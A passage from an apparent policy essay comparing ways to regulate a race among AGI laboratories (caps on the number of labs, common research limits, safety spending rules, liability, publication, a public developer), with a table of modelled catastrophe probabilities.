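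The design of a tax matters here. A tax on profits after research costs would not slow anybody, because it takes the same percentage of the gain from research as of the cost. A tax on the winner's revenue with no deduction for research would work like a smaller prize. So would a rule that the winner pay half the prize into a fund that all developers share equally, because only the other half would depend on winning. (Such a fund would attract new developers who wanted a share, so it might need an entry rule of its own.)

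Gan's model allows a rough comparison of several policies with a cap. All the rows except the second have three laboratories.

| Policy | Research share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 50% | 75% |
| Cap of two laboratories | 11% | 53% |
| Prize depends half as much on arriving first | 8% | 49% |
| Prize falls from a half to a quarter of what is at stake | 8% | 49% |
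| Every laboratory must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One laboratory nearly stops, others free to respond | 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common limit of 10% on research | 10% | 52% |
| Common limit of 5% on research | 5% | 40% |

The cap does about as well as a common limit of 10 or 11 per cent, which would keep the third laboratory in business. The common limit that is best for the laboratories, counting only their own gains and losses, is lower. It reduces the risk to 6 per cent, but nearly stops capability research and stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the laboratories accept at most a year's delay, the risk under the best limit is 47 per cent. A limit is harder to police than a cap, though, because inspectors must know what each laboratory does with its computers, not just which companies have them.

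Safety standards as a condition of entry do surprisingly badly in the table. When all three laboratories have to spend more on safety, each month of haste becomes less dangerous, so they race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. A standard would do much better in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If every team had to reach a safety level of 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10 per cent, however many teams competed. But the safety level in that model is the actual probability of avoiding disaster, which no regulator can observe. Gan's regulator can only require an input, such as safety spending, and laboratories can respond by racing faster. A real standard would perform somewhere between the two, depending on how well audits can predict accidents.

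Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below their critical market size. Below it, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms put some of them into safety. Above it, the effect is reversed. If a government capped the field and also limited laboratories' total computing power, rather than how they use it, the limit might therefore undo some of the cap's benefit.

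Liability would make a developer pay for the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm has the right incentives when its share of the harm equals its share of the combined benefit to itself and its customers. If customers gain £3 for every £1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. With competitors, the advantage of being first still tempts firms to release too early, so liability would not be enough. It also can't do much about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

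Publishing research would remove that advantage more directly. If every laboratory released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace that the best common limit would set. He notes that actual releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

One of the other proposals would make the field larger by adding a public developer that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a developer can sometimes improve the outcome, partly because its private competitors become more cautious. A cap that counted every developer equally could keep the public developer out.
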